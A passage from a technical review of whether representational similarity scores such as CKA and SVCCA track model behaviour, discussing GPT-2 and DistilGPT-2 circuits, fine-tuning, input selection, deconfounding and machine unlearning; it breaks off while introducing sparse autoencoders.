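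*Convergence Without Understanding* tests much larger models. Its main analysis covers 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems, 200 each from mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. For all 91 pairs of models, the researchers compared CKA at the last input token with whether the models answered correctly and whether they agreed with each other.

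In 83 of the 91 model pairs, CKA was lower on problems where the two models gave the same answer than on problems where their answers differed. If CKA tracked agreement, it should have been higher where they gave the same answer.

| Problems on which the two models gave | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| The same answer | 0.906 |
| Different answers | 0.951 |
| Two correct answers | 0.897 |
| One correct and one wrong answer | 0.935 |
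| Two wrong answers | 0.959 |

CKA was also higher on hard problems, which at most four of the 14 models solved, than on easy ones, which at least ten solved (0.897 against 0.830). SVCCA was also higher on hard problems (0.847 against 0.793). The difference in CKA was about the same when the researchers added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

The paper's explanation is that models spread their attention widely over a problem they can't solve, which makes their activations more alike. In six models, attention was more spread out on harder problems, but this is only a correlation.

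The difference in CKA between hard and easy problems varies by subject. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 for science and 0.084 for common misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for everyday reasoning. In mathematics, it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). The simple average of the four differences is about 0.02, well below the overall 0.067, so part of the overall difference may arise because the hard and easy groups contain different mixtures of subjects.

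Sample size is also a concern, because the paper uses the ordinary CKA formula, which is biased upwards when there are few inputs. The hard and easy groups contain only about 200 problems each, but they are similar in size, so the bias should affect them about equally. The sets of problems on which two models agree or disagree vary in size from pair to pair, and a smaller set will tend to have a higher CKA. Comparing CKA between these sets would be more convincing with equal numbers of problems or the debiased estimator. Even so, the comparison provides no evidence that high CKA means the models agree.

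The researchers also split each model's layers at the point where a linear probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Mean CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models process the question similarly but produce their answers differently. However, the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 in deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with this drop. The size of the drop therefore probably depends on how they chose and matched the layers.

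Untrained versions of the models, with random weights, had a higher mean CKA (0.864) than the trained models (0.612). Davari and colleagues had seen something similar in image classifiers. In the early layers, a network trained on correct labels had high CKA with both a network that had memorised random labels and an untrained one, even though their filters looked completely different and their features were not equally useful when tested with linear probes. A high CKA between two trained networks is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the same thing, unless it exceeds the value for untrained networks of the same design.

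Finally, the study looked for information about correctness that the models shared. A linear probe trained to predict one model's successes from its activations predicted another model's successes with 66% accuracy, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe used changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a test with more problems. Switching off single attention heads could change far more, up to 63% of the answers in one model. This shows that those heads were important in general, though they may not have carried the shared information. It also shows that a component can have a large effect on the answers without being visible in a comparison of whole representations.

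### Is behaviour a fair test?

One reply is that CKA and SVCCA compare the geometry of representations, and their designers never claimed that the measures would predict behaviour. Kornblith and colleagues validated CKA mainly by matching layers, and Klabunde and colleagues present representational and functional measures as complementary. Ding and colleagues also caution against defining similarity by behaviour alone, because any small set of tasks will miss some differences. For example, some networks had similar probe accuracy but performed very differently on unusual data.

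The reply works well for some of the failures. When Ding and colleagues deleted hundreds of small components, the larger distances between inputs probably changed little, so a score that measures the overall arrangement of the inputs would change little too. Changing the readout doesn't alter the geometry, so it wouldn't affect the score either.

CKA can also give false alarms, falling even when most of the geometry is unchanged. If one input out of 10,000 moves far away, the distances among the other 9,999 stay the same, yet CKA can fall almost to 0. It can also fall when two clusters move apart, although the geometry within each cluster stays the same. CKA depends mostly on the directions and inputs that vary most, and even a researcher who cares only about geometry may want to know about the rest.

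The reply also doesn't justify the conclusions that people commonly draw from these scores. Davari and colleagues list studies that used CKA to explain which layers are responsible for forgetting, or what a network carries over from one task to another. Those are claims about what networks can do, so they also need behavioural evidence.

Geometric similarity does track behaviour in some tests, however. In Ding and colleagues' tests on BERT, CKA correlated strongly with probe accuracy when the differences were large, as between distant layers. Yamins and Nayebi also cite work by Bo and colleagues in which RSA and CKA tracked behaviour better than ridge regression, which scores how well one representation linearly predicts another.

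Yamins and Nayebi think this ranking may depend on the networks studied. Many of the networks in Bo and colleagues' study had random filters and performed poorly. Yamins and Nayebi expect ridge regression to do better among networks that are good at a hard task, because it can disregard duplicated or rescaled neurons that affect RSA and CKA. They leave testing this prediction to future experiments.

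## What happens to the scores when a known circuit changes?

A drop in accuracy can show that a network has lost an ability, but not which components stopped working. In GPT-2 small, researchers have traced the circuits behind a few behaviours, including indirect object identification (IOI). They can check whether one of these circuits survives a change to the model and compare the result with the CKA and SVCCA scores.

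### GPT-2 and its six-layer student

Faumi and Sumanathilaka made this comparison between GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2, a smaller model that Hugging Face made from it by knowledge distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). DistilGPT-2 has 6 layers instead of 12 and 82 million parameters instead of 124 million, but its residual stream still has 768 entries.

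To compare representations, they ran both models on 1,000 texts of 64 to 256 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They averaged the residual stream over each text's tokens and computed debiased linear CKA. They paired layers both by number and by relative depth, which matches the student's last layer with the teacher's.

| Part of the network | CKA, layers paired by relative depth | CKA, layers paired by number |
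|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Middle | 0.967 | 0.908 |
| Late | 0.790 | 0.314 |
| Mean over all pairs | 0.921 | 0.752 |

When layers were paired by relative depth, the lowest single value was 0.662, so 0.790 is probably an average over the late pairs, and the last pair may have scored lower.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka then tested two circuits, each on 1,000 prompts. One was the IOI circuit. The other was the greater-than circuit, which Hanna and colleagues described in 2023. It completes prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the right continuation is any ending above 32. Two heads in the first two layers encode the start year, and four heads in layers 9 to 11 do the comparison and write the answer. (Layer and head numbers start from 0.)

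| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| IOI accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| IOI logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Greater-than accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Probability given to later years | 0.855 | 0.750 |
| Perplexity on TinyStories | 11.54 | 17.55 |
| Perplexity on WikiText-2 | 33.02 | 49.33 |

On IOI, the student did significantly worse than the 50% it would get by guessing between the two names, so it tends to choose the repeated name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour names it has seen more often, but they didn't test this. The failure seems real, because Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, independently measured the same two models and found logit differences of 3.26 for the teacher and −0.29 for the student.

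The greater-than result is less clear-cut. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report that the student recovers 87.7% of the teacher's performance (0.750/0.855). But a model that spread its probability evenly over all two-digit endings would score about 0.5 if the start years were also evenly spread. Above that baseline, the student would keep about 70% of the teacher's advantage. The five sample prompts in the paper have start years ending in 02 to 06, for which almost any ending is later. Still, the student clearly does much better on this task than on IOI.

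They also used direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component's output adds directly to the score of the right answer. On IOI, the teacher's layer 9 contributed 2.74, while no layer of the student contributed more than 0.017. On greater-than, the largest contributions came from layer 9 in the teacher and layer 4 in the student. Head 1 in the student's layer 4 had almost the same attention pattern as head 1 in the teacher's layer 9, with an average correlation of 0.945.

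### How the comparison head reached layer 4

Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation actively moved the comparison head to an earlier layer. The student's starting weights suggest a simpler explanation.

*A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021) reports that DistilBERT, a six-layer student of BERT, started with copies of its teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. Hugging Face published the training code for DistilBERT and DistilGPT-2 together in *Distil*. If DistilGPT-2 started from the same layers of its own teacher, its layer 4 began as a copy of the teacher's layer 9, and head 1 in that layer began as a copy of the comparison head. The layers on either side of that head in the teacher, 8 and 10, would have been dropped.

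Haskins and Adams provide some support for this. They matched heads between the two models by each head's role in continuing number sequences and, separately, in IOI. The table shows four of their matches.

| Role | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting numerals | layer 4, head 4 | layer 2, head 4 |
| Moving numerals to the last token | layer 7, head 11 | layer 3, head 11 |
| Computing the next number | layer 9, head 1 | layer 4, head 1 |
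| Attending to the previous token (IOI) | layer 4, head 11 | layer 2, head 11 |

Every row is what we would expect from copying, including the head number, which would agree by chance only one time in twelve. The last number-sequence match is the same pair of heads that Faumi and Sumanathilaka found on the greater-than task.

Other results fit this account less well. Haskins and Adams matched the teacher's Duplicate Token, Name Mover and Induction heads to student heads with different numbers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that head 5 in the student's layer 1 mattered nearly as much for greater-than as head 5 in the teacher's layer 1, although by this account the student's head was copied from the teacher's layer 2. Training presumably changed the roles of some heads after the copying.

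The starting weights also matter for explaining why IOI failed. Faumi and Sumanathilaka point out that 19 of the circuit's 26 heads lie in layers 6 to 11, which a six-layer model doesn't have, and suggest that a circuit survives if its critical steps fit into the student's depth. But the student would have started with 15 of the 26 heads if Hugging Face copied layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, or with 12 if it copied the even-numbered layers. The greater-than circuit also depends on heads in layers 9 to 11, so late heads alone can't explain why it survived and IOI failed. IOI may have failed because it needs more steps in sequence and breaks if it loses any one of them, but neither paper tests this.

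Haskins and Adams's patching experiment has a related problem. They tested seven student heads that have the same layer and head numbers as IOI heads in the teacher, and found that patching them restored very little of the behaviour. If the copying account is right, only the two in layer 0 started as copies of the corresponding circuit heads, so the weak effects of the other five are little evidence of whether the teacher's early IOI heads survived. Haskins and Adams did find a close match for a Previous Token head, and weaker matches for an Induction head and a Name Mover.

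### What the CKA values say about the circuits

On TinyStories, the late layers had an average CKA of 0.790. Both circuits depend on late layers of the teacher, but the student failed at IOI and mostly kept the ability to do greater-than. No one could have predicted from the CKA values alone which task the student would fail.

CKA may still be able to detect the loss of IOI. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the circuits on special prompts but computed CKA on stories, where averaging over up to 256 tokens dilutes any signal at a single token. CKA might have been much lower on the IOI prompts, particularly at the last token.

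CKA fell most in the late layers, where the teacher's Name Movers are. The value of 0.790 is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the CKA between two copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds. The near-perfect value in the early layers also needs careful interpretation, because the student probably started with copied weights there. The relative-depth pairs that Faumi and Sumanathilaka list for CKA even use the teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, although their pairing formula gives 6 and 8 instead of 7 and 9.

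The student had also become worse in general. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about half on both datasets. Faumi and Sumanathilaka correctly argue that perplexity didn't reveal the loss of IOI, but such a large increase does indicate that much else changed too. Any of those changes could have lowered CKA in the late layers. The comparison shows that a model can lose a known circuit and still have a mean CKA of 0.921, but it doesn't show how the loss itself affected CKA.

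They also compared single heads. For each of five teacher heads that they classify as Name Movers (Wang and colleagues counted three), they searched for the most similar head among the student components with the largest direct contributions. The best matches had CKA values between 0.18 and 0.52, and none of them favored the indirect object the way the teacher's heads do. They computed these values on attention patterns, which show where a head gets its information but not what it outputs. The values are also fairly low, so they aren't a good example of high CKA despite a lost function.

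One head matched to a Name Mover had a CKA of only 0.18 with it but an attention-pattern correlation of 0.78, and it still didn't do the Name Mover's job. A head can have nearly the right attention pattern over a whole prompt and miss the one entry that matters, the attention from the last token to the indirect object.

Heads in two models can match closely even when one model depends on its head more than the other does. When Haskins and Adams removed the head that computes the next number, the logit difference on number sequences fell by 35% in the teacher and 78% in the student. The two heads have similar attention patterns, but the student has fewer other heads that can compensate.

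Haskins and Adams propose a score that takes the task into account, and argue that it can detect changes to critical circuits that CKA and SVCCA may miss. They first remove each head and MLP in turn and record how much the logit difference drops. Dividing by the largest drop in the same model gives each component an influence $I$ between 0 and 1. They then match each teacher component $c$ to the student component $\pi(c)$ with the most similar activations. If $S$ is the similarity of a matched pair and $M$ is the number of pairs, the score is:

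$$A = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c} S\big(c,\pi(c)\big)\,\Big(1-\big|I_T(c)-I_S(\pi(c))\big|\Big)$$

The similarity score between GPT-2 and its student, DistilGPT-2, was 0.945 on number sequences, which the student can continue, and 0.918 on indirect object identification (IOI), which the student gets wrong more than half the time.

The formula helps explain the small difference because it averages over all 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small. If most of them have little influence on the task in either model, most paired components will have similar influence whether or not the student can do the task. Dividing by the largest drop also removes the absolute size of the effects, so a student with a few weak contributions can look like a teacher with the same pattern of strong ones.

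### Where fine-tuning changes a model

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the layers that fine-tuning changes most are responsible for the new ability. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They used six datasets, two each for judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French.

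They calculated how far fine-tuning had shifted each attention head's attention weights, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. They also converted each layer's activations directly into a prediction, to see how early in the network the right answer appeared, and computed CKA between the original and fine-tuned models at every layer, with one row per token.

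To measure causal importance, they used edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation to the path patching that Wang and colleagues used on IOI. An edge $u \to v$ is the connection through which component $u$ contributes to the input of a later component $v$, for example from an S-Inhibition head to a Name Mover. Path patching tests an edge by replacing $u$'s contribution to $v$ with a value from a corrupted prompt and recording how far a performance measure $\mathcal{L}$ falls. But the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small form more than 11,000 such edges, and path patching needs a separate run for each.

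EAP estimates the result without carrying out the replacement. Let $a_v$ be the input to $v$ on the intact prompt $x$, and let $\Delta a_{u\to v}$ be $u$'s contribution to it on the intact prompt minus its contribution on the corrupted one. A first-order Taylor expansion gives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patched}}(x) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) - \big\langle \nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x),\ \Delta a_{u\to v}(x)\big\rangle$$

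The gradient $\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}$ measures how sensitive performance is to small changes in $v$'s input. Its dot product with the actual change is the estimated drop in performance, and the edge's score is the size of the average drop over the dataset:

$$S_{u\to v} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\big\langle \nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x),\ \Delta a_{u\to v}(x)\big\rangle\big]\Big|$$

For each pair of prompts, this takes one run on the intact prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass to compute the gradients, however many edges there are.

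Li and colleagues defined $\mathcal{L}$ as the logit difference between the right answer and its strongest competitor. For longer answers, they summed this difference over the tokens. To corrupt an input, they masked the words that express sentiment, the answer in the passage, or the whole English sentence. They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each model and dataset, and added up the scores in each layer to measure that layer's importance.

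The important edges were concentrated in relatively few layers, while the changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were not necessarily the most important ones. CKA was lowest in the last tenth of the layers, at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of the internal change is "only weakly correlated" with causal relevance.

They don't give a coefficient for that correlation, however. The coefficients they report are for a separate question, whether fine-tuning on one task does more damage to another task when the two share many important edges. A weak correlation would also be hard to establish, because GPT-2 small has only 12 layers and each gives one data point, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Their figures are good evidence that the most changed layer need not be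 the most important, but they don't establish how strong the correlation is.

### How far to trust the 400 edges

Li and colleagues tested their choice of edges with two interventions. Keeping only the top 400 edges and setting the contributions of all the others to zero preserved at least 90% of the original performance. Replacing the contributions of the top 400 with values from the corrupted prompts lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 edges chosen at random.

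So the selected edges do matter more than others, but replacing random edges does a surprising amount of damage. If 400 edges are nearly sufficient, replacing 400 others should do little harm. One possible reason is that a value from a corrupted prompt can give later components wrong information, whereas a zero only removes information. An edge's importance would then depend partly on the kind of intervention.

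In GPT-2 small, the four hundred edges connected 80 to 109 of the 144 attention heads, depending on the dataset, whereas the whole IOI circuit has 26. In Llama-2-7B, they connected 88 to 270 of the 1,024 heads. Using the same number of edges for every model therefore selects a larger share of the heads in a small model than in a large one.

EAP's linear approximation can also be very inaccurate where the network's response is far from linear, as in the softmax function that produces attention weights. Suppose a head puts 99% of its attention on one of two tokens, and the corruption would reduce this to 1%, a change of 0.98. Near 99%, the softmax is almost flat, with a slope of 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. The difference between the two tokens' raw attention scores has to change by about 9.2 to produce the reversal, so the linear estimate is only 0.0099 × 9.2, or about 0.09. EAP can therefore give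 far too low a score to an edge that controls a head whose attention is concentrated on one token.

EAP can also underrate redundant components such as Backup Name Movers, because it estimates each edge's effect while the rest of the network works normally, and these heads matter most when the main Name Movers fail. It also averages effects across prompts before taking the absolute value, so an edge that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half scores zero. Patching the top 400 edges as a group confirms that they matter together, but it can't show which important edges EAP ranked too low.

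### Change and importance are different quantities

Li and colleagues used CKA to compare the models' hidden states, which carry forward changes from earlier layers, so a low CKA at the last layer doesn't mean that the last layer's own computation changed most. EAP, by contrast, assigns importance to particular components. To make the two measurements more comparable, one could give each layer's original and fine-tuned versions the same input and compare what they add to the residual stream.

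Even a perfect measure of how much a component changed may not show how important it is. Li and colleagues measured importance in the fine-tuned model, where a component can be essential because of what it learned before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning didn't change it, a CKA of 1 is correct. Their findings are a good reason not to assume that the layers with the lowest CKA are responsible for a task, but they don't show that CKA missed a change in a circuit.

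Earlier circuit studies, as Li and colleagues summarise them, also found that fine-tuning often reuses existing mechanisms. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, or keeping track of facts about the things a text mentions, and found that fine-tuning preserved and strengthened the existing mechanism rather than building a new one. Xu Wang and colleagues (2025) followed circuits through fine-tuning on mathematical tasks and found that it mainly reorganised the connections between components rather than adding or removing components. Li and colleagues' results cover more kinds of task and are compatible with both findings, although Li and colleagues didn't track how any one circuit changed.

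Both kinds of change are awkward for similarity scores. Take strengthening first. In the eleven-direction example, suppose fine-tuning doubles the task signal, so that its variance rises from 1 to 4. The covariance between the old and new signals is 2, so:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{10\times 10^2 + 2^2}{\sqrt{10\times 10^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{10\times 10^2 + 4^2}} = \frac{1004}{\sqrt{1001 \times 1016}} \approx 0.996$$

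Replacing the useful signal with noise gave a CKA of 0.999. Doubling the signal instead lowered CKA about four times as much. SVCCA with a 99% cutoff was 1 in both cases.

Reorganised connections resemble the changed readout in the earlier example. If a head starts reading from a different earlier head, the outputs of both earlier heads can stay exactly the same. The change appears only in the later head's output, and only if the two sources carried different information on the comparison inputs.

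Li and colleagues do have more direct evidence that changes to particular components matter. Fine-tuning on one task usually damaged performance on a different kind of task. When they froze the components that both tasks relied on and trained only the rest, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that changes to the shared components caused some of the damage. But they compared this with training the whole model, and freezing any large set of components might have helped.

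### A more direct test

None of these three comparisons involves changing only a circuit's heads and then measuring CKA or SVCCA for whole layers. Distillation and fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model, so a lower score could result from changes outside the circuit. Ding and colleagues' deletion experiment on BERT was better controlled, but they chose which components to delete based on their variance rather than their function.

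GPT-2 small would suit the missing test because its IOI circuit is already known. A researcher could replace the outputs of the circuit's heads with their outputs on sentences containing unrelated names, leave the weights unchanged, and record both the logit difference and the similarity scores after each layer. Replacing only the three Name Movers would not be enough, since the Backup Name Movers would restore most of the behaviour. Replacing the S-Inhibition heads or the whole circuit should disrupt it more.

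The same intervention would need scoring on several sets of inputs. Using ordinary text, with activations averaged over tokens, would match how Faumi and Sumanathilaka used CKA. Using IOI prompts, with activations taken at the last token, would show whether the score responds to the intervention when the circuit is active. With 768 columns, SVCCA needs well over 1,536 inputs. The prompts should vary in wording as well as in names, so that a few sentence templates don't account for most of the variance.

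The test would also need a control that replaces the same number of heads outside the circuit, matched by layer and by the amount of variance they write. Under the earlier simplification, in which all 157 terms of the final residual stream contribute equally, replacing any 26 of them with unrelated signals lowers CKA to (131/157)², or about 0.70. Any 26 heads would produce that drop, so there would be evidence that the score tracks the IOI circuit only if replacing the circuit's heads lowered it more than replacing the control heads did.

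Running the test on different inputs would also help separate two explanations for a high score. If CKA stayed high on stories but fell sharply at the last token of IOI prompts, the main problem would be the choice of inputs. If it stayed high on the IOI prompts too while the logit difference collapsed, the more likely cause would be the way CKA weights directions by variance.

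## Can the same scores be aimed at the task?

When a network loses the ability to do a task, CKA and SVCCA can miss the change because so much else in the comparison stays the same. A researcher can exclude some of that by comparing only inputs that involve the task, only activations at the token where the answer appears, or only the components that compute the answer.

The rare-signal version of the eleven-direction example shows how much this can help. In that version, the direction that carries the answer is active on only 1% of the inputs. Suppose a single attention head writes only that direction.

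| What the researcher compares | Linear CKA | SVCCA (99% of variance) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer, on general inputs | 0.99999 | 1 |
| The whole layer, on task inputs only | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| The output of that one head, on task inputs only | about 0 | about 0 |

The head's output contains only the changed signal, so the two networks' versions of it have nothing in common.

We could lower the score from 0.99999 to 0 only because we knew which inputs activate the signal and which head writes it. For IOI, Wang and colleagues had to find this out by patching. Someone comparing GPT-2 small before and after fine-tuning could instead score each of its 144 heads, but this would pick out every changed head, whether or not the task depends on it. If the two networks were trained separately, the researcher must first match their heads, which was already difficult for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. A real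 head can also write in up to 64 dimensions, so larger signals in its output may dilute a small one.

### Choosing the inputs

The ICLR Workshop on Representational Alignment ran a contest that tested how much the choice of inputs matters. In *The Re-Align Hackathon* (2026), some entrants had to find the 20 vision models with the most similar representations, and others had to find 1,000 images on which models' representations differ most. Both tracks used CKA to measure similarity.

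*Dogs aren't Cars*, which describes winning entries to both tracks, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images. If the images show dogs, cars and furniture, any competent classifier puts dogs near other dogs and far from cars, so all the models' similarity matrices have the same large blocks. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, an entry to the image track, points out that centring doesn't remove this block pattern. Using only pictures of dogs of various breeds removes it and exposes the models' disagreement about individual images.

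A calculation shows how strongly categories can dominate. Suppose the images come from ten categories, and half of each representation's variance separates the categories, which takes nine directions. The other half separates images within a category and is spread evenly over 100 directions. If two networks agree exactly about the categories and not at all about the images within them, then with a total variance of 100:

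$$\text{CKA} = \frac{9\times(50/9)^2}{9\times(50/9)^2 + 100\times 0.5^2} \approx 0.92$$

On images from a single category, CKA would be about 0.

In the other track, the models with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA. *Dogs aren't Cars* suggests that these models lacked the capacity for idiosyncratic representations and kept only what any competent classifier needs. This is plausible, and it is another reason not to treat high CKA as a sign of a rich shared representation. Low CKA on dog pictures also doesn't show that the models differ in how well they tell breeds apart, because they may instead differ in how they represent the pose or the background.

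Some sets of inputs make different systems look alike. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with RSA, but its simplest case compares two similarity matrices, as CKA does. One system measured the similarity of two objects by the distance between them in a two-dimensional feature space, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. Two objects in the same direction but at different distances from the origin are different for the first system and identical for the second. In a set of birds and bicycles, objects that were farther apart also tended to have larger angles between them, so the two matrices were highly correlated. In a set of dogs and aeroplanes, they did not, and the correlation was low, even though neither system had changed. Dujmović and colleagues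 found similar effects with real brain recordings, and they argue that the nested categories in commonly used datasets make such coincidences likely.

IOI prompts could have the same problem. If the indirect object were always the first name in the sentence, a network that selects the unrepeated name and one that copies the first name could carry the same answer signal at the last token. Varying the order of the names would make their signals differ.

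The task inputs also need to vary in their answers. If the answer to every task input in the eleven-direction example were yes, the eleventh activation would be constant in network A, and centring would remove it. A network whose eleventh neuron was always 0 would then have a CKA of 1 with A, even though it no longer encoded the answer.

Restricting the inputs usually leaves fewer of them, which inflates ordinary CKA. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), ordinary CKA rose after adding noise to a representation or shuffling the inputs so that the rows no longer corresponded. Debiased CKA didn't have this problem, so it is safer for a small set of task inputs.

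### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Another option is to keep the inputs and subtract what they have in common. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, start from the observation that two images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the early layers of any network, even a random one. They compute a similarity matrix $K^0$ for the raw inputs and use linear regression to remove it from each network's matrix:

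$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K^0, K\rangle_F}{\langle K^0, K^0\rangle_F}$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The corrected matrix may have negative eigenvalues, which a valid kernel cannot have, so the method sets these to zero and rescales the rest. Deconfounded CKA is the ordinary CKA of the two corrected matrices.

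In their first example, they made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained image classifier. The first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained classifier and a fine-tuned copy. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. This example used only 20 images. In a larger test, they compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, and checked whether each pair scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs did with deconfounded CKA, while none or 28% did with ordinary CKA, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block on, no more than 4% did with either score.

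The correction helps with a task only if the irrelevant variation also appears in the input similarities. In the original eleven-direction example, where the task signal has a variance of 1 on all inputs, suppose $K^0$ reflects exactly the ten irrelevant directions. Subtracting it leaves only the task signal, and CKA between A and B falls from 0.999 to about 0. If $K^0$ reflects only five of the ten, CKA is still 500/501, or about 0.998. A researcher comparing language models would also have to choose how to measure the similarity of two texts, and that choice determines what the correction removes. If the answer depends on something that also makes the inputs similar, the correction could remove the task signal too. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that this kind of regression can prevent false conclusions when the confounds are unknown.

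### Choosing the token

Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, measured CKA between each layer's input and output on texts from the fine-tuning task, at the token from which the model makes its prediction. This is the last token in GPT-style models and a special token called CLS, at the start of every text, in BERT-style models. They used the scores to decide which layers to fine-tune with LoRA, a method that saves resources by freezing a model's weights and training small matrices added to them. To save more resources, they trained these matrices in only half the layers, choosing those with the lowest CKA.

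In the BERT-style models, CKA between the first layer's input and output was close to 0, which always made that layer appear extremely important. But the CLS token has the same vector in every text before the first layer, so all the rows of the input matrix are identical, and centring turns them into zeros. The formula for CKA then gives 0/0. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012), an earlier paper on this kind of score, requires the centred matrices not to be zero. Software that returns a value near 0 presumably does so because of rounding error or a small constant in the denominator. Ogawa and colleagues left the first layer out of the selection after finding that this changed performance by less than 0.2 percentage points on average.

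In GPT-2, this problem would affect the first token at every layer if every text started with the same token. A token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's activations would be identical across texts. The last token of an IOI prompt is much more useful. If all the prompts have the same length and end in "to", that token also starts with the same vector in every prompt, but attention heads then add information about the names. Centring removes the constant part and keeps what the heads added.

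However, aiming CKA at the task didn't make it much better than a fixed rule for choosing layers. On a collection of language-understanding tasks, RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, scored only 0.2 percentage points higher with the six layers selected by CKA than with the middle six. On mathematics and coding tasks in three larger models, the CKA selection beat the middle layers in 13 of 24 comparisons. A layer's low CKA shows that it transforms its input a lot, but the task may not require that layer to learn anything new.

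### A forgotten class of images

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain training data from a finished model. Scores aimed at the task can reveal something here that the model's outputs don't. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) tested seven methods for removing one class of images from a CIFAR-10 classifier. The result should ideally resemble a model trained from scratch without that class, so they trained ten such models as a reference. They then computed CKA between the unlearned and reference models at the last layer before the class scores, separately for images of the forgotten class and of the other nine.

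The table shows four of the methods. The last column gives the forgotten-class accuracy of a linear probe trained on all ten classes.

| Model | Accuracy, forgotten class | Accuracy, other classes | CKA, forgotten class | CKA, other classes | Probe, forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.1% |
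| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.0% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.7% |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.4% |

All four methods look about as good as retraining when judged by accuracy alone. But on the forgotten class, their CKA with the retrained models is clearly below the range of 0.777 to 0.836 that Yong and colleagues found among the retrained models. Without that range, a score of 0.6 would be hard to interpret.

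The score depends heavily on which images are used. The original model still recognises the class it should have forgotten, but on images from the other nine classes it scores 0.916, which is within the range for retrained models (0.914 to 0.936). A comparison using only those images would not have distinguished it from a retrained model.

CKA on the forgotten class does not measure how much the model has forgotten. If the matrices are centred on those images alone, as linear CKA requires, the average position of the class drops out. The score then describes how images of the class are arranged relative to one another, not whether they are separate from other classes. The probe tests that separation, and by that measure SCRUB is almost identical to retraining and POUR-P is the worst of the seven methods. By CKA, however, POUR-P is closer to retraining than SCRUB is. Yong and colleagues measure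 the shift in the average position separately, by comparing its direction with that of the shift caused by retraining.

SVCCA and CKA also give partly different results. Both scores are high in the early layers and separate the models better at the last layer. But in the final two layers, a retrained model held out for comparison has a lower SVCCA than CKA with the reference, so the unlearned models seem closer to retraining under SVCCA. Yong and colleagues prefer CKA because Kornblith and colleagues found it better at matching layers between networks with different random starting weights. That is a reasonable argument for using CKA to compare separately trained networks, but it doesn't establish which score better reflects forgetting. Yong and colleagues also used only one retrained model for the SVCCA comparison, without a calibrated range.

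Finally, they fine-tuned the models on five images of the forgotten class and recorded how many epochs (passes through the training data) each model needed to recognise the class again with 90% accuracy. Seven of the ten retrained models reached that level, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD needed 25 to 35, so it had probably kept useful information. But Amnesiac, which had a much lower CKA, didn't recover in any of three runs. A low aimed score can reveal a hidden difference without showing how it affects behaviour.

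### Matching learned features

All these choices require some idea of where the task is. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may help to find it by splitting a representation into learned features. It converts each activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are 0, and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

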